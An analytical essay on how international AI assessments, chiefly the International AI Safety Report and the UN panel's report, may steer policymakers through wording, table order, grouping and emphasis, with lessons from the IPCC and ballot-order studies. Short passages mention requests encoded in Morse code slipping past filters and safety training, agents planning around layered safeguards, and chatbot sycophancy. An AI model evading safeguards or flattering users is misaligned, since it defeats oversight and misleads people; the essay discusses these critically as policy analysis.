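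A critic could say this plainly breaks the promise. The sentence tells a particular group of people what not to do, and a legislature could turn it into a law with few changes. It also seems to settle a question the section had left open. The section's first page gives "more rigorous testing before release" as an example of a special requirement that open-weight models might or might not face, but its last page says their developers should do additional testing.

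The defence is also strong. The sentence states its goal, avoiding catastrophic harm, so it fits the pattern "if you want G, do X". It is about what developers should do and leaves open whether a government should make them do it, so someone who opposes all AI regulation could agree with it. The advice is also undemanding, since a developer could run the tests, find a serious danger, publish the weights anyway and still have followed it. The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, wants evidence that the risks are under control before anyone publishes.

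The defence holds if the promise is read literally, because a standard for developers is not a specific government policy. But the section still makes recommendations in the ordinary sense, and an official could reasonably take the sentence as support for mandatory testing.

It is also too broad, because it covers every developer of open-weight models, including a student who publishes a tiny model that could not cause a catastrophe. When Bengio and colleagues wrote about benefits, they limited their claim to models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Here they set no such limit, although their stated goal gives a reason to test only models that might be dangerous. They warn that predicting a model's dangers may be difficult, but they don't mention what the extra tests would cost a university or a small company.

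### The drawback of red lines

Elsewhere in the risk-management chapter, a small inconsistency in a table affects how readers see prohibitions. The table describes nine ways to reduce risk, including acceptable use policies, monitoring, companies' if-then commitments, and "red lines", which are fixed limits on what AI may do or what people may use it for. It gives a drawback only for red lines, which Bengio and colleagues note can be hard to agree on and enforce.

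Both problems are real, but a voluntary if-then commitment is at least as hard to enforce, since the company that made it can usually change it. The table omits this, so a reader who skims it could conclude that red lines are controversial and everything else is standard practice.

In the usual version of the disease problem, people read only the good side or only the bad side of the sure program, but both sides of the gamble. One explanation of the results is that people like an option more when they see only its good side than when they see both. Earlier studies typically found that the framing effect disappeared when people read both sides of both programs. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 American adults and found that some of the effect remained. Listing a drawback for every entry in the table would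 therefore make the comparison fairer, but it might not remove all the influence of the wording.

Bengio and colleagues do this in a later table on technical safeguards, where each of the seventeen entries includes a limitation. Content filters, for example, are very effective but need extra computation and remain vulnerable to some attacks.

Still, the red-lines entry is hardly evidence of a bias against prohibitions. The drawback takes up one sentence, and the main text's criticism of companies' safety frameworks is much harsher, including that firms kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. More than thirty people wrote the report, and they may not have agreed on a format for the tables. But the text and the table reach different readers, and officials in a hurry often start with the table.

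The contrast is sharper because some companies' own frameworks contain something very like a red line. Bengio and colleagues compare these frameworks in a table that lists Meta's rule against releasing a model in its "high" risk tier and a similar rule at Naver, a South Korean company. The table gives no drawbacks for these rules or any other company's.

### Acting early or waiting

The report's "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, is a better example of balanced wording. Officials who fear overregulation and those who fear a catastrophe will both find their main worry in it.

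Some of the wording is a little unfair to both sides. Bengio and colleagues describe the alternative to early action as waiting for "conclusive" evidence, but few opponents of new AI laws ask for that much, and many would be satisfied with better evidence than there is now. The warning about "entrenching" ineffective measures is a little unfair to supporters of new laws, because it makes laws sound permanent when a legislature can repeal them or set an expiry date.

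The balance changes for open-weight models. A reader who has just learned that nobody can recall a published model may conclude that a government should restrict first, since it can lift the restriction next year. This is a respectable argument for caution, but the report never states it openly, so it doesn't give the replies either. With a year's delay, everyone who would have used the model goes without it for that year. The delay may also achieve little if developers abroad publish something similar in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues themselves estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

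### Who is responsible in the UN panel's wording

Critics have also found slanted wording in the UN panel's *Preliminary Report*, including in its definition of AI. In a July 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio compares that definition with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act kept that change but described AI systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which at least implies a designer. The UN panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

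Salvaggio calls the result "the system from nowhere". His best example is the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. He replies that companies trained the models on human ratings that rewarded flattery, and that executives then chose to release the models.

This difference affects which mitigations an official considers. If the report presents sycophancy as something chatbots develop, she will probably look for a technical fix or a warning to users. If it presents sycophancy as the result of a company's decisions about training and release, she may also consider legal duties for the company, or liability when a user comes to harm. The panel can therefore steer her towards technical measures without comparing them with legal ones.

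Salvaggio overstates the case in places. Engineers often say that a model developed a behaviour when they mean that nobody intended it, and it would be misleading to suggest that companies design every fault on purpose. He acknowledges that he agrees with one sentence in the panel's report: "The primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". He complains that this appears once, on page 38, while the definition affects everything else. Still, he is right that the panel could have named the companies without taking a side on how to regulate them. Bengio and colleagues come closer to doing so when they write that training a model too hard for human approval can make it sycophantic.

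Bengio and colleagues' section on open weights has a milder version of the same problem. They most often blame harm on "malicious actors" who remove a model's safeguards. They describe the company that published the model mainly as no longer able to control it, although the company chose to give up that control. They say it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open model to do harm, but they don't set out the main answers, which include holding the developer liable, holding only the person who modified the model liable, and dividing responsibility between them.

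## Order, grouping and emphasis in lists of mitigations

A writer who describes every mitigation fairly must still choose which to list first. Bengio and colleagues use alphabetical order in their section on risk-management practices. They cover ways to identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk in four tables, with 37 entries in all, and they state in each caption that the methods are "listed alphabetically". The first entries in the tables are therefore bug bounties (rewards for people who find flaws in a system), audits, acceptable use policies and documentation.

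### What alphabetical order can prevent

Readers can see from the captions that the order is alphabetical, so they have no reason to think the writers prefer acceptable use policies, at the top of the mitigation table, to release strategies, at the bottom. Alphabetical order also means the team of more than thirty writers does not have to agree on a ranking, which would require criteria and weights.

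The alphabetical order still depends a little on the writers, because they choose the names. "Red lines or prohibitions" is eighth of the nine mitigations, but it would have been third if the writers had called it "bans". Nothing suggests that anyone chose names to affect the order, and a translation would change it anyway.

A bigger problem is that people may pay more attention to what they read first, even if they know the order means nothing. An official who has only ten minutes will probably start at the top and may stop once she finds something she can use.

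Elections are useful for studying this effect because some states draw the order of candidates by lot. California listed candidates alphabetically until 1975, when its Supreme Court ruled that doing so violated equal protection. Bengio and colleagues use the same alphabetical order for mitigations to avoid favoring any of them. The California legislature replaced alphabetical ballots with a lottery, in which officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random to make a new alphabet for each election. The resulting order applies in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each district after that, the name at the top moves to the bottom.

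In *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, Ho and Imai (2008) used this lottery to study 473 candidates in 80 races between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, they detected no advantage for major-party candidates listed first, but minor-party candidates did benefit. In primaries, where voters choose among members of one party, major-party candidates generally gained one to three percentage points from being listed first. Ballot order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primaries. In nonpartisan races, the candidate listed first gained two or three points (the article gives both figures).

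These effects are smaller than some earlier estimates. Jon Krosnick and two colleagues calculated that George W. Bush's share of the California vote in 2000 was 9.5 points higher where he was listed first than where he was listed last. Ho and Imai think such large figures come partly from testing many candidates separately, since a few will show a big effect by chance.

They attribute the pattern to the effort of reading about each candidate, which leads some voters to stop when they expect to gain little by reading on. Voters can learn a lot from a party label with almost no effort, which would explain why order matters more in primaries and nonpartisan races, where labels are uninformative or missing. More recently, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, studied more than 29,000 local elections in California with randomly ordered ballots, and also report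 that candidates listed first receive more votes.

An official without AI training is in some ways like a voter in a nonpartisan race, because she can learn little from names like "bowtie method" and "Delphi method" in the second table about whether she needs either one. An experienced regulator would recognise the names and could go straight to the entry she wanted.

But a government can adopt several mitigations, so the tables are more like a list of ballot propositions, each of which voters can approve or reject, than a list of candidates for one office. Texas has drawn the order of its propositions by lot since 1986, and those at the top have done no better than those at the bottom. Order is therefore most likely to matter when a ministry has room for only one new measure, and even then the ballot studies suggest a small effect. If 11% of officials would choose a measure listed in the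 middle of the table, perhaps 14% would choose it if it were listed at the top.

California's rotation of ballot order spreads the advantage of being listed first among the candidates but doesn't remove it. A printed report has only one order, so its writers can't do the same. A website could shuffle the entries for each visitor, but that would make the tables harder to cite and may not be worth the trouble for such a small effect.

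Bengio and colleagues don't always use alphabetical order. Their table of technical safeguards sensibly follows the stages of a model's life, from choosing training data to tracing what the finished model produces. The table comparing twelve companies' safety frameworks begins with OpenAI and Anthropic and ends with G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, but the caption doesn't explain the order. Readers could take it for a ranking of the companies or their frameworks. Alphabetical order would have put Amazon first and avoided any suggestion of a ranking.

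### One entry or six

Writers who list measures alphabetically still have to decide how to divide them into entries. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) argue in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* that people tend to spread money and choices over whatever categories they see. They call the result "partition dependence" because the allocation depends on how the options are partitioned. They found it in four of their studies, when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread pleasant experiences over time, or picked things to consume from a menu.

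Suppose a ministry official has $36 million to spend on reducing AI risk and divides it evenly among the measures on a list. The list could have four entries: company practices, licensing, liability and compute thresholds. Or its author could split company practices into six entries, such as user vetting and continuous monitoring, and keep the other three as they are.

| How the list presents company practices | Entries in the list | Share for company practices | Amount |
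|---|---|---|---|
| As one entry | 4 | 1/4, or 25% | $9 million |
| As six entries | 9 | 6/9, or 67% | $24 million |

The longer list contains no new measures, but company practices receive $15 million more.

Few officials would divide a budget this mechanically. A more realistic one might start from her own judgment and drift part of the way towards an even split. If company practices deserve a share *m* on the merits, and she gives the even split a weight *w*, their share is

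(1 − w) × m + w × (entries for company practices / all entries).

Suppose she thinks they deserve 40% of the budget, and gives that judgment a weight of 0.7 and the even split a weight of 0.3. They then get 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 25% = 35.5% with the short list and 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 67% = 48% with the long one. The grouping still changes their share by 12.5% of the budget, or $4.5 million.

The effect of grouping probably varies a lot between readers. Fox and colleagues found weaker partition dependence among people with more relevant experience and among those with stronger preferences. A ministry with its own AI specialists would therefore probably be less influenced by the grouping than one that relies on the assessment. The effect also seems to depend on the task. In one of the original experiments, people choosing sweets from several bowls tended to spread their choices over the bowls. Other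 researchers later tried versions of that experiment and found no clear effect, although they did not dispute partition dependence in general.

The report's mitigation table happens to match the longer list in the example. Six of its nine entries are mainly things a developer does with its own models: acceptable use policies, user vetting, behaviour specifications, continuous monitoring, if-then commitments and release strategies. The other three are defence-in-depth, monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, and red lines.

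The table could have divided the same material differently. Red lines are described as limits on capabilities, impacts or types of use, and each of these could have been a separate entry. Company practices would then have had six of eleven entries, or 55%. The table could also have combined acceptable use policies with user vetting, since both concern who may use a model and for what. But it makes sense to keep them apart, because a company can publish rules for users without checking who its users are. The table reflects how developers organise their work, which is reasonable, but this gives developers' work the most entries.

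Experts group similar measures differently. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, sorts current safeguards into five practices: filtering training data, further training to make a model safer, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Filtering training data is one of these five practices but one of seventeen safeguards in the 2026 report's technical table. An official who divided her budget evenly among the items on a list would give filtering 20% using GovAI's list and about 6% using the 2026 report's. GovAI also counts evaluations as a safeguard, while the 2026 report puts them in a separate table on analysing risk. GovAI's list has reason to be shorter because it covers only extreme misuse, but neither grouping is obviously correct.

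### Is "layering" a finding or a recommendation?

The text around the alphabetical tables gives some entries much more emphasis than others. Threat modelling (working out in advance how a harm could come about) is last of the seven entries in its table, but Bengio and colleagues then call it "prominent" in a heading. They describe benchmarks and model evaluations as "common". Both words describe how widely a method is used, which readers can check. But the heading for defence-in-depth and release strategies is "important mitigation tools", which is a value judgment.

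Defence-in-depth means using several independent safeguards so that one can hold when another fails. It is fifth of nine entries in the mitigation table, with a two-sentence description. But it is the only mitigation with both its own figure and a heading that covers the executive summary's whole discussion of remedies. The figure is a "Swiss cheese diagram" in which each layer has holes but the layers together stop most threats. The heading is "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management".

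The heading can reasonably be called a finding. Suppose three safeguards each miss 20% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.8% of attacks (0.2³) will get past all three. Bengio and colleagues compare this to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together can prevent many infections. As long as a new safeguard doesn't weaken the old ones, adding it can't let more attacks through. The heading also doesn't specify which safeguards to combine or whether any law should require them, so an opponent of regulation could accept it.

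The first argument for calling it a recommendation is that, as Bengio and colleagues write in the same chapter, evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk-management practices "remains limited". They report that developers increasingly combine safety training with filters and monitors, but this doesn't show how much harm layering prevents. Their claim that layering can offer "much stronger protection" therefore rests mainly on logic and on experience in other fields.

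The logic depends on independence, which is part of the definition of defence-in-depth but may not be true of real safeguards. Vaccines and masks fail for different reasons. A request in Morse code, by contrast, might get past both a filter and a model's safety training, because neither was built with Morse code in mind. Suppose 5% of attacks use a trick that defeats all three safeguards, and each safeguard independently misses 15.8% of the rest. Each one alone still misses about 20% of attacks, as before. Together they now miss

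5% + 95% × 0.158³ ≈ 5.4%,

which is almost seven times as many as under full independence. Three layers are still much better than one, but less so than the diagram's separate slices of cheese suggest.

AI agents could make this problem worse, because they may look for ways round every safeguard at once. Qinghua Lu, the UN panel member who called for new safeguards in September 2026, also said that layered safeguards and other established practices "may not be enough" as agents become more capable. According to the same United Nations press release, it is an open question whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. An agent that could do this would be a common cause of failure for all the layers. Lu's remark counts against treating layering as a general solution, though she was not arguing against layering itself.

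The heading also leaves out cost. With a fixed budget, a company might have to choose between one filter that misses 5% of attacks and three cheaper ones that each miss half. Even if the cheaper filters fail independently, together they miss 12.5% (0.5³). Layering is more robust if the extra layers are free or the money has no better use.

Bengio and colleagues limit the claim only later in the report, where they write that defence-in-depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use and "may play less of a role" for systemic risks, such as widespread job losses. The heading in the executive summary has no such limit, although systemic risks are one of the report's three main categories.

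On balance, the heading states a finding too broadly. The claim that "adding independent safeguards reduces the chance that an attack succeeds" can be made without recommending anything. But making it the headline for all of risk management implies that combining measures is the main thing an official should learn about the subject. That is advice about a general approach, so it doesn't break the promise to avoid specific policy recommendations, but it is less neutral than it looks. People who favour one decisive measure, such as a ban on developing certain systems, would dispute that many imperfect layers are the right way to think about the problem.

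### What ministers and journalists picked out

In his foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, named model evaluation, risk thresholds and if-then commitments, but not layering. In the alphabetical tables, model evaluation is seventh of fourteen entries, risk thresholds are eleventh of fourteen, and if-then commitments are seventh of nine, so being at the top of a list evidently did not decide his choice. All three get long discussions in the main text, which fits the idea that length matters more than position, but he may have cared about them before he saw the report. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named no mitigation in his foreword to the same report.

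Bengio and colleagues write in the executive summary that risk-management practices "include" threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting. IISD's news item, which also said that the report "recommends" layering, said that it "highlights" these three practices. A reader of the news item would think the writers had selected them from the 37 entries as especially valuable, when they had only given examples. Any writer who gives examples in a summary risks this misreading, and alphabetical tables a hundred pages later can't correct it.

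Bengio and colleagues write in the section on technical safeguards that defence-in-depth "may be needed to prevent certain harmful outcomes". CADE strengthened this claim when it wrote that layered safeguards "will be necessary", dropping both the "may" and the limit to certain outcomes.

Readers can also use the report to argue for something it emphasises less. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) starts from the evidence gaps that the report documents. It presents a guide proposing that governments make society less vulnerable to harms and keep the ability to adapt, instead of only trying to predict harms. Tiedrich was a senior adviser to the report, so she had little need of its headings to form an opinion. Bengio and colleagues write in the report that there is little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work for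 AI.

These few readings are weak evidence of the report's influence. The ministers were writing ceremonial forewords, and nobody knows what they or the news writers would have written if the tables had been ordered differently or the executive summary had used another heading.

### How to measure the effect

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning equal numbers of officials to eight versions of the same chapter, each with the same facts. The versions would cover every combination of three differences: tables in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order, company practices as one entry or six, and layering presented with a heading and figure or in a plain description. Before and after reading, the officials would divide an imaginary budget among the measures and name the one they would adopt first. They would also say whether they thought the report had recommended anything.

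The number of officials needed depends on how big the effect is. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two equal groups, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, each group needs about

n = 16 × (s / d)²

people, where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If officials' budget shares typically vary by 25 percentage points and the grouping shifts them by 12.5, as in the example above, 64 people in each group would be enough. If being listed first raises the share of officials who choose a measure from 11% to 14%, each group would need about 1,900. Researchers could probably recruit enough officials to detect a large grouping effect, but not an order effect as small as the one on Californian ballots.

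Students would be easier to recruit, but they would probably show a larger grouping effect than experienced readers, since Fox and colleagues found the effect weaker among people with relevant experience. The researchers should also fix their analysis in advance, because an experiment with eight versions and several measures has many chances to produce an accidental finding. A team preparing to repeat the work by Fox and colleagues took this precaution and would collect no data until reviewers had accepted its plan, according to *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence*, from PCI RR, a service that reviews study designs.

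## Two bodies that described options without ranking them

The UN panel has published one preliminary report and the *International AI Safety Report* has had two editions, so it is too early to know how well they will keep their promises. Two older bodies made similar promises and have longer records. The IPCC has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, and the Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995. Both described options without saying which was best, but critics accused both of taking sides.

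### How governments approve a climate summary

The IPCC has three working groups. According to IISD, the first covers the physical science of climate change, the second covers its impacts, and the third covers mitigation, which here means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. The third group's work is the closest equivalent to the AI assessments' chapters on managing risk.

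Each group writes a long report and a short summary for policymakers. Governments accept the long report as a whole but go through the summary line by line, and every delegation must agree to every sentence and figure. If they cannot agree on a passage, they can delete it, as the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) explains. The deleted material stays in the long report, which far fewer officials read.

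The scientists also attend, and they can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2014) describes an example from a session in Copenhagen. Saudi Arabia wanted a note beside a graph of carbon dioxide emissions to say that scientists had not assessed other greenhouse gases because of limited data. The scientists replied that this would be scientifically incorrect, and the statement was not added.

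This procedure is slow, but a government that has approved a summary will find it hard to dismiss the findings later. Because the AI assessments do not need government approval, a delegation cannot remove a paragraph on licensing from them, but governments also have not committed themselves to the findings.

The IPCC did not start out neutral about policy. In *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, Mahony describes its first assessment, from 1988 to 1990, as essentially a forum where governments negotiated both the science and the politics of climate change. The third working group openly debated policy alternatives. Several developing countries disliked this because most participants came from richer countries and might end up designing the world's climate policy. In 1990 the UN set up a separate negotiating committee, which drafted the 1992 climate convention. The third group's next report,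 in 1995, had the drier subject of "economic and social dimensions".

The IPCC became policy-neutral largely because of a dispute over who should host the negotiations. The UN used the same arrangement for AI from the start, creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue side by side.

### The burning embers

The 1992 convention commits governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it does not define "dangerous". For the IPCC's 2001 report, the second working group drew a diagram, known as "burning embers", to help governments decide for themselves what was dangerous. Each column shows a broad kind of risk, such as extreme weather or harm to threatened ecosystems, and its colour deepens as the temperature rises. The group blurred the colours to show that it was uncertain where each level of risk began.

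The authors wanted to estimate how each risk grows with temperature and leave governments to decide how much risk was too much. According to Mahony, a reviewer for the US government objected that the diagram came too close to prescribing policy because it implied there was enough evidence to judge what was dangerous. Other reviewers thought it put the danger too far off. When the authors revised the chapter for the next report, a US reviewer found it almost "theological", while a German reviewer wanted more about 2°C, which was then gaining support as a political target.

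The 2014 draft covered both the 2°C and 1.5°C targets. When governments met to approve the summary, British delegates, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines from the figure so that it would "appear scientifically neutral".

A dotted line at 2°C is not a recommendation, and an official could find 2°C on the temperature scale without it. The line does affect what she looks at, since she will probably compare the risks on either side of it and pay less attention to 1°C or 3°C. But governments had already adopted 2°C as a goal, and the line would help them see how much risk they would still face if they met it. Drawing a second line at 1.5°C also made the figure fairer to countries that wanted a stricter target. Deleting the lines would have made the figure less useful and only slightly more neutral.

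Mahony (2015), in *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity*, notes that some people have used the diagram to argue that climate change becomes dangerous at a particular global threshold, and others to argue that no such threshold exists.

### The carbon budget

In Copenhagen, delegates argued over the statement that keeping warming below 2°C "will require" limiting total carbon dioxide emissions since 1870 to less than about 2,900 billion tonnes. Brazil called "will require" too prescriptive. The authors answered that the statement was a fact about the climate system. They were right, because it specifies only what the 2°C goal requires, and governments can still reject that goal.

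Saudi Arabia had a better objection. The draft gave the limit only for a probability of more than 66%, and Saudi delegates wanted the figures for lower probabilities as well. These ended up in footnotes. About 1,900 billion tonnes had already gone into the air by 2011, which leaves the following amounts:

| Chance of staying below 2°C | Limit on total emissions since 1870 | Left after 2011 |
|---|---|---|
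| More than 66% | 2,900 billion tonnes | 1,000 billion tonnes |
| More than 50% | 3,000 billion tonnes | 1,100 billion tonnes |
| More than 33% | 3,300 billion tonnes | 1,400 billion tonnes |

A government willing to accept a one-in-three chance of meeting the target can allow 40% more emissions than one that wants a two-in-three chance. Physics can't determine which chance is acceptable, because that depends on how bad missing the target would be. The drafters had made that choice for their readers. Saudi Arabia, an oil exporter, presumably had its own reasons for wanting the larger numbers included, but its request made the summary more neutral.

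Delegates had no shared definition of neutrality to settle such arguments. Third World Network reports that at the same session the authors revised a disputed box and said it presented the findings "in a policy neutral way". Saudi Arabia supported the new text. Australia thought the box could stray outside the IPCC's remit if done wrongly.

### Whose emissions grew?

Six months earlier, in Berlin, governments had cut material from the summary on mitigation. The draft had broken down the growth in emissions by country income, using the World Bank's four groups (low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high). According to Third World Resurgence, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the Bahamas and many other developing countries objected. They said the method was flawed, replaced the usual division into developed and developing countries, and would hurt them in the UN climate negotiations.

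A hypothetical example shows what they had to fear. Suppose emissions rise by 10 billion tonnes in a decade, with upper-middle-income countries adding 7 billion, lower-middle-income countries 2 billion and high-income countries 1 billion. If countries are divided as usual into developed and developing, developing countries account for 9 billion tonnes of the increase. If they are divided by income, a group that includes China and Brazil accounts for 7 billion, and the poorest countries for none. Readers who see the income groups are more likely to ask why China should have lighter duties than Germany.

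Income groups are more informative, since "developing countries" puts China together with Chad. But the UN convention assigns duties by the older division, so changing the categories could affect negotiations. The starting date of an emissions chart also matters, because an earlier one makes the countries that industrialised first look more responsible. When governments met to approve the next mitigation summary, Brazil and India wanted a chart to begin in 1850 instead of 1990, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21 March* (2022) records. All these versions could be accurate and free of recommendations, but each would help a different party.

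Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the mitigation group in 2014 and likes to describe advisers as map-makers, denied that governments had turned the text into a summary *by* policymakers. He singled out the loss of material evaluating past climate policies, on which he would have liked more agreement. He warned that the IPCC risked becoming less relevant to policy unless it found a way to include policy assessments in the summaries that governments approve.

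His complaint is relevant to the AI assessments. A minister choosing between a tax and a ban will want to know how earlier taxes and bans turned out, but a government whose own policy failed has reason to object to a paragraph reporting that failure. Line-by-line approval can therefore keep recommendations out of a summary but also make its coverage of options worse.

Delegates can also make an option hard to recognise. In 2022 the draft listed plant-based diets among the ways to reduce emissions. Kenya, Argentina, South Africa and Brazil preferred "balanced diets". The authors explained that, according to the research, the reduction comes from replacing animal protein with plant protein. Governments still deleted "plant-based foods" from one passage and settled elsewhere on "balanced, sustainable healthy diets" with a footnote. A minister could easily read that phrase without realising it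 refers to eating less meat.

De Pryck argues that the IPCC should accept its political role or become obsolete. Accepting that role would at least make episodes like this easier to discuss, but delegates would still have to agree on a text.

### An option that barely existed

Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage removes carbon dioxide from the air. Plants take in the gas as they grow, a power station burns them, and equipment on the chimney captures the gas for burial underground. Many scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 report relied heavily on this technology, which hardly anyone had built.

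Removing carbon dioxide later appealed to the people who made the scenarios, probably because it let governments in the scenarios cut emissions more slowly now and still meet the target. With 1,000 billion tonnes left to emit and annual emissions of about 40 billion, the budget would last 25 years. If power stations later removed 5 billion tonnes a year for 50 years, the world could emit another 250 billion tonnes. The budget would then be 1,250 billion tonnes and last about 31 years.

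Critics such as Oliver Geden and Kevin Anderson saw this as telling policymakers what they wanted to hear. The 2014 report did not recommend the technology, which has nonetheless appeared increasingly in national plans and scenarios since 2015, including those of Britain's National Grid. Mahony thinks this seems to support the idea that a scenario can help bring about the future it describes.

The order of events doesn't prove that the scenarios were the cause. Governments that promise to reach net zero have to offset whatever emissions remain from flying and farming, so they might have turned to the technology anyway. Even so, this is probably the best example of an assessment that steered its readers without recommending anything. An AI assessment could do the same by describing a safety technique that nobody has built, if governments then relaxed because they expected it to arrive.

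The 2014 scenarios depended on conditions, and the summary that governments approved in Copenhagen disclosed some of them. It warns that costs can rise substantially if bioenergy with carbon capture or certain other technologies are unavailable, and that removing carbon dioxide has its own risks. Leaving out bioenergy with carbon capture would have steered readers too, because the remaining scenarios would have made limiting warming to 2°C look nearly hopeless.

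The scenarios were less even-handed. Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen, whom Mahony cites, say the IPCC acted as a "corridor-maker" because it kept to pathways that made sense in standard economic models. Policies that give up economic growth as a goal hardly appeared, though modellers have since begun to explore some.

### Do the scenarios favour a carbon price?

In 2024 Hector Pollitt and four co-authors argued that the IPCC's mitigation scenarios unintentionally prescribe a policy. The Cambridge Trust for New Thinking in Economics' *The Role of the IPCC in Assessing Actionable Evidence for Climate Policymaking* summarises their paper. They say that in nearly all the models behind the scenarios, a single global carbon price is the best policy and anything else wastes money. Readers may conclude that governments need only set a price, and that regulations and subsidies are inferior substitutes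 for countries where a price is politically impossible.

The way many of these models work explains much of this. The modeller sets a limit on emissions, and the computer searches for the cheapest way to stay within it. Suppose steel and cement makers together have to cut 40 million tonnes. The next tonne costs steelmakers 2*s* dollars when they have already cut *s* million tonnes, and it costs cement makers 6*c* dollars when they have cut *c* million. The total cost in millions of dollars is

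s² + 3c², with s + c = 40.

The total cost is lowest when cutting one more tonne costs the same in both industries, so that 2s = 6c. Steelmakers then cut 30 million tonnes and cement makers 10 million, at a total cost of $1.2 billion. Cutting the next tonne would cost $60 in either industry, which economists call the shadow price. A carbon tax of $60 would produce the same result. A regulation that made each industry cut 20 million tonnes would cost $1.6 billion, so it is inefficient in the model.

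Suppose the regulation pushes cement makers to develop a process that halves their costs, and the tax would not have done so. The regulation then costs $400 million in steel and $600 million in cement, and the $1 billion total is less than the cost under the tax. A model that leaves out this kind of invention will always favour the tax, even when the regulation would cost less.

Two studies fit the description. *Implication of Paris Agreement in the context of long-term climate mitigation goals* uses "climate policy" to mean a limit on emissions or a carbon price. *The impact of financing cost differences on global energy and industry decarbonization* represents climate policy mainly through carbon pricing, and a global carbon tax keeps the world within its carbon budget at the lowest cost. These studies show how a carbon price can enter as part of the method, though they are too few to show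 what nearly all the models do.

Pollitt and colleagues offer another model, E3ME-FTT, for comparison. It simulates how economies and technologies respond to particular policies instead of searching for the cheapest route, so a government can use it to test a detailed package of measures. Some of them helped develop it, so they have a stake in the comparison. Pollitt and colleagues admit that it does not meet all their own objections, and think that doing so would take a large collection of different models.

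Scenario modellers do not seem to have replied to the paper directly, but an earlier note suggests how they might. Guivarch and Rogelj (2017) explain that models typically assume or produce an "implicit shadow price" for carbon. This price measures how hard it is to meet the limit, so a modeller could say that a scenario with a $60 price leaves governments free to get the same cuts by regulation. That is a fair defence of the modellers' intentions, but it doesn't help a minister choose a regulation, because the model contains no comparison of regulations.

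Modellers have also examined the weaknesses of their own tools. *Exploring the possibility space* (Keppo, Butnar and colleagues, 2021) reviews what the models can and cannot do. One of its co-authors, Jean-Francois Mercure, later worked on the Pollitt paper. The study of financing costs compares a uniform 5% cost of capital with costs that differ by region and industry. Betz recommends varying assumptions in this way.

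The IPCC's authors also at least partly disclosed the assumption. The 2014 summary's paragraph on the cost of mitigation refers to a single global carbon price, and the authors kept the word "price" when Saudi Arabia wanted "market". The estimates are therefore conditional on that price, but they are still not even-handed, because one policy is the standard and the others are presented as departures from it.

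It is less clear that this steers anyone. The Cambridge Trust for New Thinking in Economics also reports that policymakers rarely use the mitigation reports to design policies, and mostly cite the IPCC to justify acting at all. If so, few of them have adopted a carbon price because of the scenarios. The bigger problem may be that they look elsewhere for help with the details of policy.

### A chart of options by cost

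The 2022 mitigation summary has a chart that looks more like a ranking. For each option, such as solar power or better forest management, a bar shows how much it could cut emissions in 2030, and colours show the cost per tonne. India and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete the chart. Brazil also wanted it deleted unless the authors could fix costs it considered misleading. Brazil complained, for example, that the figures for electric cars left out charging stations. Sweden and many other countries defended the chart as useful.

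Governments approved the figure after adding several explanations. The caption says that the costs are net lifetime costs, that they are uncertain, and that the authors extrapolated them from studies of separate sectors. A footnote explains that the cost of nuclear power includes long-term storage of waste. Germany had asked about this because such storage does not yet exist.

The chart groups the options by sector without ranking them. Readers can easily rank them themselves, but the order depends on what they want. Suppose option A could cut 4 billion tonnes at $10 a tonne, B could cut 1 billion while saving $5 a tonne, and C could cut 3 billion at $80 a tonne. The order by size is A, C, B, and the order by cost is B, A, C. A beats C on both, so anyone who cares only about size and cost has to prefer A to C. The chart therefore in effect partly ranks the options by two stated standards.

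The choice of 2030 also affects the order of the options. South Africa pointed out that forests need more than eight years to reach their full potential, and several countries wanted the chart to run to 2050. Supporters of 2030 answered that the cuts were urgent. The two sides disagreed about goals, and charts for both years would have served them both.

The chart is still a good model for an assessment meant to be useful without recommending anything. It shows how the options differ and names the standards, and a government that cares more about jobs or land can add its own. In Copenhagen, governments had also approved the statement that analytical methods "cannot identify a single best balance" between cutting emissions, adapting, and living with the remaining damage. AI researchers could not draw a similar chart yet, because nobody has comparable figures for how much harm audits or licensing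 would prevent.

### Advice for both parties

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to serve Congress alone. Members had complained that they lacked the executive branch's resources for judging new technology, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*. A typical OTA report explained a technology, listed what Congress could do about it, and described the likely consequences of each option without recommending one. Britain's Climate Change Committee, by contrast, makes recommendations to Parliament.

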